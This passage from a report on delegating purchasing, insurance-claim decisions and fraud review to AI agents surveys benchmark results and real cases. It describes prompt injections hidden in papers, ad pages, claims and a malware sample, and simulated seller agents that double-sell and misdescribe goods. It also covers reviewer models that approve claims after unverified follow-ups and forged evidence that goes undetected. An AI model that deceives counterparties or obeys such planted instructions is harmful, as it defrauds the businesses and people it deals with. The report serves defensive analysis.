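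Suppliers also control how fast they reply. In the simulated market, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B took the first one every time in the results Microsoft charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 buying from contractors. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times.

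That ratio is imprecise. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on only 15 purchases, and one or two different choices would change the ratio greatly. Chance can't explain the bias, at least for most models. A model choosing at random among three proposals would take the first in 14 or more of 15 purchases about twice in a million tests. It would take the first in 9 or more, which matches GPT-4.1's 60%, in about 3% of tests.

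Taking the first offer costs the buyer nothing if the later ones are no better. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a related test of list position. If the proposals were also identical, the result shows only that agents didn't wait. The losses with longer lists suggest that taking the first offer does cost the buyer money when offers differ.

Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on the models of late 2026, but related studies suggest that the tendency to stop early can change. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent with three possible buyers. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the others, and missed another with a budget of $40.11. After training, it asked all three to pay the list price of $34.99 before deciding whom to pursue. This is one example from the seller's side, but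 exploring the options first would also help a buyer.

A purchasing department can also remove the advantage without retraining anything, by using ordinary software to hold all the offers until a deadline and then show them to the agent together, as in a sealed-bid tender. The agent may still favour whichever offer is listed first. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, showing each choice twice, once in each order. Five small, weak models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, regardless of price or quality. Kireyev counts the other 23 as weighing the options, but his threshold is generous, because one of them still picked the first hotel 80.7% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge an AI shopper by adding a marketing cue, also found a strong bias towards the first option.

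Even without a position bias, a model's preferences can affect what the company buys. Given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Kireyev estimated that for one extra point of guest rating on a $250 room, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 more and GPT-5.4 Nano $500 more. By these estimates, a hotel that used fake reviews to raise its rating by a fifth of a point could charge GPT-5.4 about $21 more and Nano about $100 more. The dollar amounts changed when Kireyev changed the format of the question, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A company that moves its purchasing agent to a cheaper model in the same family may therefore start paying much more for higher ratings, real or fake, unless it tells the agent how much quality is worth.

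### Terms and delivery: promises the supplier can't keep

Once the agent has chosen a supplier, the earlier advice on bargaining applies, but the supplier may also control the paperwork. It can hide an automatic renewal in a long tender document, or change a clause between drafts without saying so. Software can compare each draft with the last one and with the company's standard terms, so the agent doesn't have to spot every change itself.

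The supplier may also agree to terms that it can't meet. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models in a simulated market for second-hand goods. In each of three markets, 100 agents traded for 30 simulated days, and one of five models then ran 20 of them for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In 15.4% of the deals these sellers agreed, both sides confirmed completion even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described.

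Those agents had no instructions to cheat. When the researchers gave them sales targets and deadlines, agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model tried to double-sell more often. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of agreed deals that both sides confirmed even though the goods were missing or misdescribed rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The average agent's simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods that the sellers never had.

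The market's design probably raised these rates. It didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, as a shop with stock control would. A buyer who inspected an item saw the quality stored with the listing, so inspection may not have exposed a false description. Each combination of market, model and instructions also ran only once. Still, a company that buys from suppliers' agents should expect some broken promises even from honest suppliers, particularly near the end of a sales quarter.

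### Payment: invoices and changed bank details

Some BazaarBench buyers confirmed purchases before delivery. A purchasing agent that treats a supplier's "shipped" message as proof could do the same with real money. Accounts departments usually prevent this by paying only when the order, the invoice and the company's own delivery record agree. Ordinary software can do this matching, which also catches duplicate invoices and inflated quantities. The delivery record must come from the company's warehouse, because a supplier can forge a delivery note as easily as an invoice.

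Matching doesn't help when somebody diverts a correct payment. Suppose the chairs arrive, the invoice is accurate, and someone then emails to say that the supplier has changed banks. If the sender is an impostor, the agent sends the correct payment to the wrong account. The email deceives the agent rather than hijacking it, so a filter for planted instructions is unlikely to catch it.

The remedy is to confirm the change through a phone number or contact that the company already had on file, because the impostor may answer a number given in the email. People fall for this fraud too, so the agent needs at least the same check as a clerk. A later section covers limits on what the agent can pay, including signed payment authorisations.

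### What companies delegate in practice

Companies can buy automated negotiation from vendors such as Pactum. Small contracts with suppliers are a sensible place to start, because staff seldom have time to negotiate each one and no single mistake costs much. But an agent that handles 1,000 contracts worth $20,000 each controls $20 million of spending, and suppliers that find a weakness in it can tell other suppliers.

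Companies also use language models to read contracts they have already signed. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) reports that an unnamed car manufacturer used a model to search thousands of supplier contracts and found agreed price reductions that its purchasing staff had never claimed. Acting on them saved millions of dollars. This is an anecdote without a comparison group, but the practice is low-risk because a person reads each clause the model identifies, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

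A buyer considering a negotiation agent should ask the vendor for the total value of the contracts the agent has handled, the share it completed without human intervention, and how any claimed savings were calculated. Savings measured against suppliers' opening quotes can be misleading, because suppliers who expect to haggle with an agent can start with higher quotes. For a better measure, the buyer could run a controlled trial, assigning 200 similar contracts due for renewal at random, half to the agent and half to its usual process, and comparing the prices. It should also compare late deliveries and defects over the following year, since a supplier that conceded too much on price may recover the money by spending less on quality and delivery.

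### Who is bound when the agent accepts a bad deal

Suppose the agent agrees to pay $90,000 for the chairs. The company usually can't escape the contract because nobody approved the price. American states have long had electronic-transactions laws that cover this situation. Maine's version provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An agent can also form a contract with a person. In both cases, the rest of contract law determines the terms.

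The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to determine who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself change that. The agent's acceptance of the $90,000 price would therefore count as the company's own, even if another firm built and runs the agent. The company might still have a claim against that firm, but the Model Law doesn't cover such claims.

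Article 8, which countries can leave out, offers a way to escape some bad deals. It stops the supplier from relying on the agent's action if two conditions hold:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The official guide says Article 8 can apply when a third party interferes with the system or when the system works as designed but produces something unexpected. A supplier that planted an instruction to accept $90,000 would struggle to deny knowing that the buyer didn't expect the result. It might argue that the buyer should have expected it, because prompt injection is a well-known risk. That argument seems weak, because the test concerns the particular action in its circumstances. But a buyer that had ignored repeated warnings about its agent would be in a worse position.

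If a supplier simply bargains hard and holds out until the agent pays $59,000, the price is within the agent's instructions and the company will almost certainly have to honour it. If the supplier lies about the goods, for example with a forged fire certificate, the agent has acted as the company expected but on false facts. The Model Law leaves the consequences to existing rules on matters such as fraud and mistake, which in many legal systems would let the company cancel the contract. The legal scholars Cheong and Zou argue for adapting unconscionability, the doctrine under which courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair bargains, to contracts that algorithms make. If adopted, their proposal could help a buyer when a supplier exploits its agent without lying.

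*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the dispute most often cited on responsibility for AI agents. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's rules did not allow this. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It also rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

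The case supports the view that a company is responsible for what its agent tells people, but it was a small claim about wrong information, not about whether a chatbot had formed a contract. Moffatt was also honest, so the decision doesn't settle whether a customer who had tricked the chatbot into promising a refund could collect it.

It is unclear how widely Article 8 applies. The status overview that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September has no column for the Model Law on Automated Contracting, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the Model Law and UNCITRAL's other recent texts. For now, a company's own contracts may matter more. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner,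 2026) contains draft clauses for businesses, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

Contracts can also make things worse, because Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise. A supplier's standard terms could make the buyer responsible for everything its agent accepts, and the agent might accept those terms. A company can protect itself by telling suppliers in writing, before any talks, that its agent cannot commit it to orders above, say, $75,000 without a named person's signature. A supplier that received this notice would struggle to claim that it relied on the agent's acceptance of a $90,000 order. If the limit is the same for every purchase, it also reveals little about what the company would pay for chairs.

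The company still has to prove what happened. Article 8 doesn't say who bears the burden of proof, so the company should keep the original listing and every message, including any text a human reader couldn't see, and a record of the agent's actions. A right to cancel also helps little if the supplier has already disappeared with the payment.

### Which stages to delegate

Searching, comparing offers and reading contracts are the safest stages to delegate, because the agent commits no money and a person can still correct its mistakes. That holds only if someone checks the result. If staff approve whatever the agent recommends, the buyer can end up paying for a forged listing.

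| Stage | What to delegate | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Nearly all of it | Several "different" suppliers share an address, phone number or bank account |
| Shortlist | Proposing names, but not accepting credentials | The only evidence for a certificate comes from the supplier |
| Comparison | Ranking offers after a deadline, on criteria the company has set | The winner changes when software reverses the order of the offers |
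| Terms | Small, repeat contracts on standard terms | Agreed prices cluster just below the agent's limit, or unfamiliar clauses appear |
| Payment | Invoices that match an order and a delivery record, paid to an account already on file | An account changes shortly before a large invoice, or a payment has no delivery record |

A company can test the whole procurement process by adding a fictitious supplier with a forged certificate to the agent's search results every few months. If the supplier reaches the shortlist, the company should find out why nobody checked the certificate. If the supplier reaches the payment stage, several checks have failed, and the agent should stop placing orders until the company fixes them.

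## Claims adjudication: deciding on evidence the claimant supplies

An insurer seldom has its own record of a loss, whereas a purchasing department can check an invoice against its own delivery record. Most of what the insurer knows about a broken mixer or a stolen phone comes from the claimant, so an agent that decides claims has to judge the claimant's evidence, often with nothing to compare it with.

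### The steps of a claim and what the claimant controls

*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), a study of models that review requests, uses the example of a home insurance claim for a stand mixer and twelve plates, broken when a kitchen cabinet fell. An agent deciding this claim has to read the file, check whether the policy covers the accident, assess the evidence, set an amount and give reasons.

| Step | What the claimant controls | What the insurer can check it against |
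|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The claim form, letters and attachments, including any text a person wouldn't see | An image of each page as a person would see it |
| Checking cover | The account of how, when and where the loss happened | The policy, premium payments and earlier claims |
| Assessing the evidence | Photographs, receipts, repair estimates, copies of medical records | The shop, repairer or clinic, contacted directly, or an inspection |
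| Setting an amount | The list of items, their age and their stated prices | Current shop prices, standard repair rates, the policy's limits |
| Giving reasons | Nothing directly, but the reasons help the claimant prepare another attempt | The policy wording and the facts the insurer has confirmed |

Even the step that looks safest to delegate, checking whether the insurer's own policy covers the claim, can depend on the claimant's account. For example, a policy might cover a cabinet that falls suddenly but exclude one that worked loose over several years.

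*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on 3,780 motor, property and health cases, and scores the individual rule judgements as well as the decision and the payout. It found that current models are not yet consistently reliable. The cases contain 86,656 rule judgements, or about 23 each. An agent that got each judgement right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 23 right in only 79% of cases. Some mistakes wouldn't change the decision, but a company should still score the steps separately, because an agent that misreads the policy needs a different fix from one that reads it correctly but believes a forged receipt.

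### What insurers have counted

Many businesses now pay claims based on pictures. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites insurers that pay for damage to cars and homes and employers that reimburse expenses from photographed receipts. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites press reports of shoppers who allegedly sought refunds using AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods. The platforms said they couldn't tell whether the pictures were genuine.

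Counts of fraudulent claims are harder to find than examples. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports that it detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, an average of about £12,700 each. Aviva calls this a record, but the total includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, so it can't show how much fraud grew. The figures come from Aviva's own analysis and cover only claims it suspected, so better detection would raise them just as more fraud would, and they omit any forgeries it missed.

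Aviva also says that a growing number of claims, particularly in motor insurance, come with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, but gives no number. Much of the fraud it describes needs no fake image. Motor fraudsters have been moving from staged collisions to exaggerated repair costs, hire charges and injuries. Detected fraud in home insurance (excluding Direct Line) rose 15%, often because people with a genuine loss overstated it. Even a perfect image detector would miss an inflated repair bill submitted with a genuine photograph of the damage.

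The evidence from 2026 is mostly industry warnings. Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026) quotes executives at a Las Vegas conference who say that AI-generated claims are outpacing defences. Australian insurers give a similar warning about doctored photographs and invented paperwork in Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). An insurer can't tell from such warnings how many of its own claims contain a forgery. It would learn more by picking a few hundred paid claims at random and confirming the receipts with the shops.

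Honest claimants also use AI. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, argues that insurers and technology providers have work to do as more consumers use generative AI to handle their claims. A chatbot editing a claimant's account may add a plausible detail that never happened, and a phone may sharpen a photograph automatically. Most detectors check only whether AI was used on the evidence, which does not establish whether the claim is false.

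### How well people and software spot forged evidence

Tan and colleagues collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to make 1,200 matching fakes. They asked 136 people without forensic training to judge 20 images each, half of them fake. The participants missed 35% of the fakes and called 36% of the genuine photographs fake. On images from the two strongest generators, they did no better than chance.

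Their mistakes varied with what the image showed. They wrongly rejected 51% of genuine receipts, often citing creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper, and missed 29% of the fakes. With damaged electronics, they rejected fewer genuine photographs (31%) but missed more fakes (43%). Across the ten categories, people tended to miss fewer fakes where they were more suspicious of genuine images.

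The four general-purpose AI models in the same test rejected none of the genuine photographs, although a perfect score on 200 images is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%. On average, they caught only 44% of the fakes, and 6% of those from the Gemini 3 Pro image generator. Three specialist detectors did worse, catching 0%, 1% and 9% of the fakes. Asking several models didn't help much, because all four missed the same 39% of fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed about 10%.

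People and models made different mistakes, so combining them is more promising. One fake showed burnt toast with fresh tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together, while all four models confidently accepted it. But on 15% of the images, most people and most models were both wrong, and examining the picture more closely won't resolve those cases.

Newer models do better. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly and 638 genuine photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall balance, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the genuine images. FakeVLM, a specialist model, caught 67% of the fakes but flagged half of the genuine images. Most of the images concern public events, but in one case close to a claim, someone reportedly edited two parked vehicles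 out of a photograph and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard.

A vendor's test results may not carry over to a claims department. A detector called PE-518 averaged 95% accuracy on eight other image collections, with fakes and genuine images weighted equally, but scored 61% on this one. Of 126 fakes that had appeared inside posts or collages, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 62% when given the surrounding material and 34% when given only the picture, which is how a claims agent would usually receive it.

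Detectors of AI-generated images do worse on documents than on ordinary scenes. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used image generators to re-create photographs of books, receipts and tickets, and set six detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine photographs. The detectors caught between 5% and 59% of the fake documents. The best of them had caught 73% of fakes of ordinary scenes under the same conditions.

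Edits to a genuine file may be even harder to spot. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers in real bank statements, payslips and tax forms, and gave them to three experienced loan reviewers. The reviewers cited real evidence of forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements, and each time it was a mismatch between numbers, such as two versions of the same account number. None of them pointed to a visual flaw from the editing or found evidence in the 31 files where the numbers agreed.

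Three reviewers are too few to support broad conclusions about the profession, the test included no genuine files, and the study comes from Scam.ai, which has a commercial interest in forgery detection. The study still suggests two checks for invoices and medical records. Ordinary software can compare every name, date and reference number across a file more reliably than a tired reviewer. When everything agrees, the insurer can ask the repairer or clinic for its own copy, using contact details that didn't come from the claimant.

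### What sways a model that acts as a judge

The words around the evidence can also change a verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested models that mark an answer by comparing it with a correct one. When the "answer" was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, some models accepted it up to 80% of the time, even though they had been given the correct answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a claims agent reads more than one line, so its error rate may be different.

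*The Follow-Up Effect* describes a failure that a claimant could cause by accident. A reviewer model denied a customer's claim about a cabinet and explained why. The customer replied that a receipt was attached. Nobody had verified the receipt, but the model approved the claim because the customer had "now supplied a store receipt". When the researchers included the same message in a new copy of the claim, the same model denied the claim. In all seven settings they tested, models approved requests 14 to 49 percentage points more often when an unverified statement followed a denial than when it came with the original request.

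Since the wording was the same, a company can remove that advantage without teaching the agent to detect lies. After each new message, software can assemble a new file that leaves out the earlier denial and give it to a fresh copy of the agent. The file should take its facts about documents from the claims system, so that "receipt confirmed with the shop: no" stays in the file whatever the customer writes.

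An appeal to sympathy can win a concession from an agent without getting the claim approved, and it is harder to judge whether that concession is a mistake. In a case from *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, a claimant says that their father has just died and asks for the money before sending the documents. The agent refused to approve the claim but offered to prioritise its review. *FinVault* treats this offer as a weakening that later messages could exploit. That seems harsh if the claim only moves up the queue, since a considerate employee might do the same, but the offer would be a weakness if urgent claims received fewer checks.

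### Hidden instructions in academic papers

People have tried to manipulate AI assessors in academic peer review. Researchers judge each other's papers, and many now use language models to help. Like claimants, authors supply the evidence and want a favourable verdict. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 publicly posted papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Authors had often used white or microscopic text to ask for a favourable assessment.

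Early tests of instructions hidden in papers to sway AI reviewers gave very different results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction on two papers and found no clear effect, but the model had already rated both at 8 or more out of 10. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports a rise in ratings from 5.34 to 7.99. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple instructions, but many of the models accepted over 95% of papers without them.

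A lenient judge thus makes an attack look harmless, because its scores have little room to rise. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore focused on papers that a model had originally scored below 8. They added an instruction that software reads but people see as an ordinary notice, and tested 12 models on papers from three conferences. Depending on the conference, 63% to 69% of these papers rose to 8 or above with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.3% to 4.9% with GPT-5.4.

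A strict model can also appear resistant to manipulation when it isn't. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the instruction raised no paper's score to 8, but the model had scored at least 99% of papers below 8 without it, and the instruction still raised 8% to 22% of those scores. Li and colleagues also found that changing the instruction's wording or position greatly altered its effect on Gemini 3 Flash, so testing only one version can understate the risk. An insurer should test its agent on claims it would otherwise deny and count how many it then pays, because an average over all claims would mostly reflect claims it would have approved anyway.

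Authors can influence AI reviewers without hidden text. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the scientific evidence fixed and repeatedly revised the presentation in response to the reviewer's feedback. The revisions succeeded 75% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. In another experiment, AI reviewers' scores changed no more after 391 edits that broke the support for a paper's claims than after harmless edits. The survey also lists confident tone, style and framing as features that sway AI judges.

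If claims agents behave similarly, a fraudster can use a chatbot to keep polishing a false story, while an honest person who writes badly is at a disadvantage. One precaution is to have software extract the facts into a standard form, so that the agent deciding the claim never sees the claimant's prose. This removes tone, but false statements still reach the agent, and a model doing the extraction can follow instructions planted in the text.

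Comparing the text that software extracts with the page a person sees will expose much of the hidden text, but not persuasion in the visible text. Detection methods are also unreliable. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a study in which three of them missed between 40% and 100% of attacks. An easier precaution is to change what the agent is asked. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* mentions an informal test in which hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. A claims agent could likewise list every requirement that lacks confirmed evidence, and ordinary software could then check whether the list is empty. One informal test is weak support, so the insurer would have to test this approach against attackers who adapt to it.

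### Paying a false claim or denying a true one

The table applies the error rates from the image tests to a hypothetical 10,000 claims with photographs, of which 200 are fake.

| Who checks the photographs | Fakes caught, of 200 | Genuine ones flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, as tested by Yu and colleagues | 120 | 154 | 56% |
| Untrained people, as tested by Tan and colleagues | 131 | 3,508 | 96% |
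| FakeVLM, as tested by Yu and colleagues | 133 | 4,854 | 97% |

Replacing Gemini with FakeVLM would catch 13 more fakes but put about 4,700 more honest claimants under suspicion. Setting a single detector to flag photographs more readily would likewise catch more fakes and flag more genuine photographs. Because genuine photographs are so much more common than fakes, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people.

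How sure the insurer should be before it denies a claim depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, L the loss from paying a false claim and H the harm from denying a true one. Denial does less harm on average only if pL > (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + L)

Suppose wrongly denying a true £1,000 claim does £4,000 of harm (H), counting hardship, complaints and legal costs. The insurer should then deny a claim only if it is more than 80% sure that the claim is false. In the example, a claim that Gemini flags has a 44% chance of being false, which justifies a closer look but not a denial. An insurer that counts only its own payouts would have reason to deny far more claims, because wrongly denying a true claim saves it £1,000.

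In the same example, Gemini leaves 9,726 claims unflagged, of which 80 (0.8%) are fake. If a check costs £50 and always exposes a fake, checking these claims saves money on average only when they are above about £6,100. This threshold assumes that fraudsters don't react when smaller claims are paid automatically. If word spread and a tenth of all photographs were fake, the threshold would fall to about £1,200. An insurer should therefore start with a much lower limit for automatic payments than its current fraud rate suggests.

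### Laws and lawsuits on automated denials

Legislators and courts have focused on wrongful denials, especially in health insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from using software to "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition calls for the treatment. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that.

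The ban doesn't mention approvals, so the natural reading is that software may still grant a request. But the sentence that reserves the determination for clinicians doesn't distinguish between approvals and denials, so an insurer that relies on automatic approvals should take legal advice. The law also leaves a gap for fraud, because a clinician can decide whether a patient with a certain condition needs a scan but may be unable to tell that somebody invented the condition or altered the record.

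In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and their families allege that the insurer used a predictive model, nH Predict, to end payment early for care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The complaint alleges that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals correct fewer than two denials in every thousand. The share of all denials that were wrong could still be below 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

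Requiring a person to sign each denial isn't enough if the person doesn't read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and patients sued in California.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies beyond health care, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Someone whose claim the agent has paid in full has little reason to use these rights.

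### An agent that may approve but not deny

These rules push insurers towards an agent that can approve a claim alone but must refer every denial to a person. This protects honest claimants from the model's mistakes, but it also means that no person reviews approvals, which are what a fraudster wants. Forged receipts, hidden instructions and hard-luck stories all push the agent towards approval, and a fraudster needs only one attempt to succeed.

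When staff review only the claims the agent refers to them, they discover its false alarms but not its false approvals. As forgeries improve, the agent refers fewer of them, so it may look more accurate to its supervisors. Managers who want to reduce the referral workload could make this worse by tuning the agent to approve more claims.

Small automatic payments are reasonable if the insurer can afford to lose them. Ordinary software should cap the total that any policyholder, address or bank account can receive in a year, because if only individual claims were capped, people could split a large claim into smaller ones. If each automatic payment is limited to £200 and each policyholder can receive two a year, one policyholder could take at most £400, but a ring with 1,000 policies could take £400,000. The insurer also needs an overall budget for automatic payments and should check some approvals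 at random (a later section covers these checks).

Referring every denial to a human reviewer works only if reviewers have time to examine each claim well enough to disagree with the agent. If the agent refers 1,000 claims a month and each needs 15 minutes, the insurer needs 250 hours of staff time a month. Reviewers should form a view before they see the agent's recommendation. Partial payments need the same review, since paying £50 on a £300 claim denies most of it. To test the reviewers, the insurer can include some valid claims with a recommendation to deny and count how many the reviewers approve.

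**Appeal to a person** is essential for claimants, but it is a weak check on the system because so few may use it. The appeal should go to someone who can telephone the shop or order an inspection, not back to the agent, which may reverse its decision just because the claimant objected. The reasons given for a denial should help an honest claimant without coaching a forger. From "We could not confirm this purchase with the shop", a claimant can see what to put right, while a list of the flaws in the receipt would help a forger produce a better one.

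Before letting an agent approve claims, an insurer can test it on pairs of claims that differ only in whether one decisive fact is true. Some of the true claims should be badly written and some of the false ones polished. The insurer should also test each false claim with a planted instruction to the agent, and again with an unverified follow-up after a denial. If either raises the share of false claims the agent pays, the insurer should confirm any document an approval depends on, either through a human reviewer or with the document's issuer.

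## Fraud review: screening people who study the screen

Of the four roles, fraud review gives a dishonest counterparty the most chances to learn how the agent decides. A fraudster who sends payments gets a decision on each one, often within seconds, and can adjust the next, while an insurance claimant usually gets one decision and perhaps an appeal. Most of the people the agent checks are honest customers who never know they were checked.

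### From an alert to a decision

Automated rules raise an alert when something looks unusual, such as a large transfer to a new payee or a customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list (people and organisations the law forbids a bank to deal with). A reviewer gathers the records and either clears the alert, which ends the matter, or escalates it to an investigator, who can block the payment, close the account or report the customer to the authorities. Marketplaces vet new sellers in a similar way, and advertising platforms check ads before showing them.

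Most published results from agents in this role come from banks and their suppliers. Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025) describes an agent that compares details such as names, dates of birth and locations, then recommends either "Acknowledge" or "Review". Nasdaq Verafin (2026) reports that more than 650 financial institutions have adopted its agents, and that the sanctions agent has cut the work of reviewing alerts by up to 90%. The company also announced a feature that lets agents close false alerts without a person, which its *Agentic AI Workforce* presents as a setting each institution can choose.

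First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) says AI agents halve the time it needs to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports the same 50% reduction for sanctions alerts and for the extra checks on high-risk customers.

Other suppliers are also automating compliance work. Bretton's *What ‘Bank-Grade’ Agentic AI Really Means* advertises up to 100% automation of first-level sanctions reviews. Rolfe's *FIS and Anthropic take aim at banks’ AML burden* describes an agent for money-laundering investigations that leaves final decisions to people, and mentions BMO and Amalgamated Bank as expected participants. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow* reports that Dun & Bradstreet has connected its database of company risks to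 Claude to automate the verification of customers and businesses.

Most of these figures come from companies selling the agents and measure time saved or work automated. A buyer also needs to know how many criminals the agents cleared.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes a million transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its rules catch 90% of the frauds and wrongly flag 1% of the honest transactions. They raise 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are real. In general, if a share π of transactions is fraudulent, and the rules flag a share s of the frauds and a share f of the honest transactions, the share of alerts that are real is

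sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Catching more fraud barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the rules caught all 1,000 frauds, about 9% of alerts would be real. The false-alarm rate f matters far more because it applies to 999,000 honest transactions. It would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% before half the alerts were real.

At 20 minutes per alert, the bank's staff spend 3,630 hours on review, 3,330 of them on honest customers. Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic Sanctions Analyst* says most sanctions alerts also turn out to be false, and that the volume tires analysts and makes their decisions inconsistent. Those are good reasons to want an agent that clears alerts.

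But they also make a bad agent hard to recognise. In this example, an agent that closed nine alerts in ten at random would cut the work by 90%, and 92% of its clearances would be correct. It would also clear 810 of the 900 frauds. The bank should therefore measure what share of frauds the agent clears, and do so separately for those in which somebody has tried to influence the agent.

An attacker wants the review to clear a fraudulent payment, because the money then leaves even though the bank's rules correctly flagged it. If the bank uses past decisions to tune its rules, a wrongly cleared fraud may also make the rules less likely to flag the next one.

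### Attempts seen in the wild

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page apparently designed to get an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 prompt injection attempts hidden from human visitors. Some of the text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement.

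In its March 2026 report, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advertising review, but also says it knows of no confirmed case where such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer, so this is evidence only of an attempt. The scammer had labelled the hiding methods layer by layer in the page's code, which suggests they were trying a list of techniques without knowing which would work.

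The report doesn't show how common such attempts are in advertising. Of the injections Unit 42 detected across the web, 9.5% were meant to get past content moderation according to the report's text, but 5.5% according to its chart. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, which Unit 42 rates as low in severity. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks.

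Email filters face a similar problem. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes phishing emails with hidden text meant to evade AI-based security. Sublime's system still flagged one of them because of signals such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. Hidden text can't change whether a sender is new, so a reviewer that relies on such facts is harder to manipulate.

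Malware authors have also tried to influence AI systems that analyse their software. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) documents a sample containing an instruction for any AI reading it to report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the instruction on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and it failed on both. The sample seemed half-finished and may have been an experiment.

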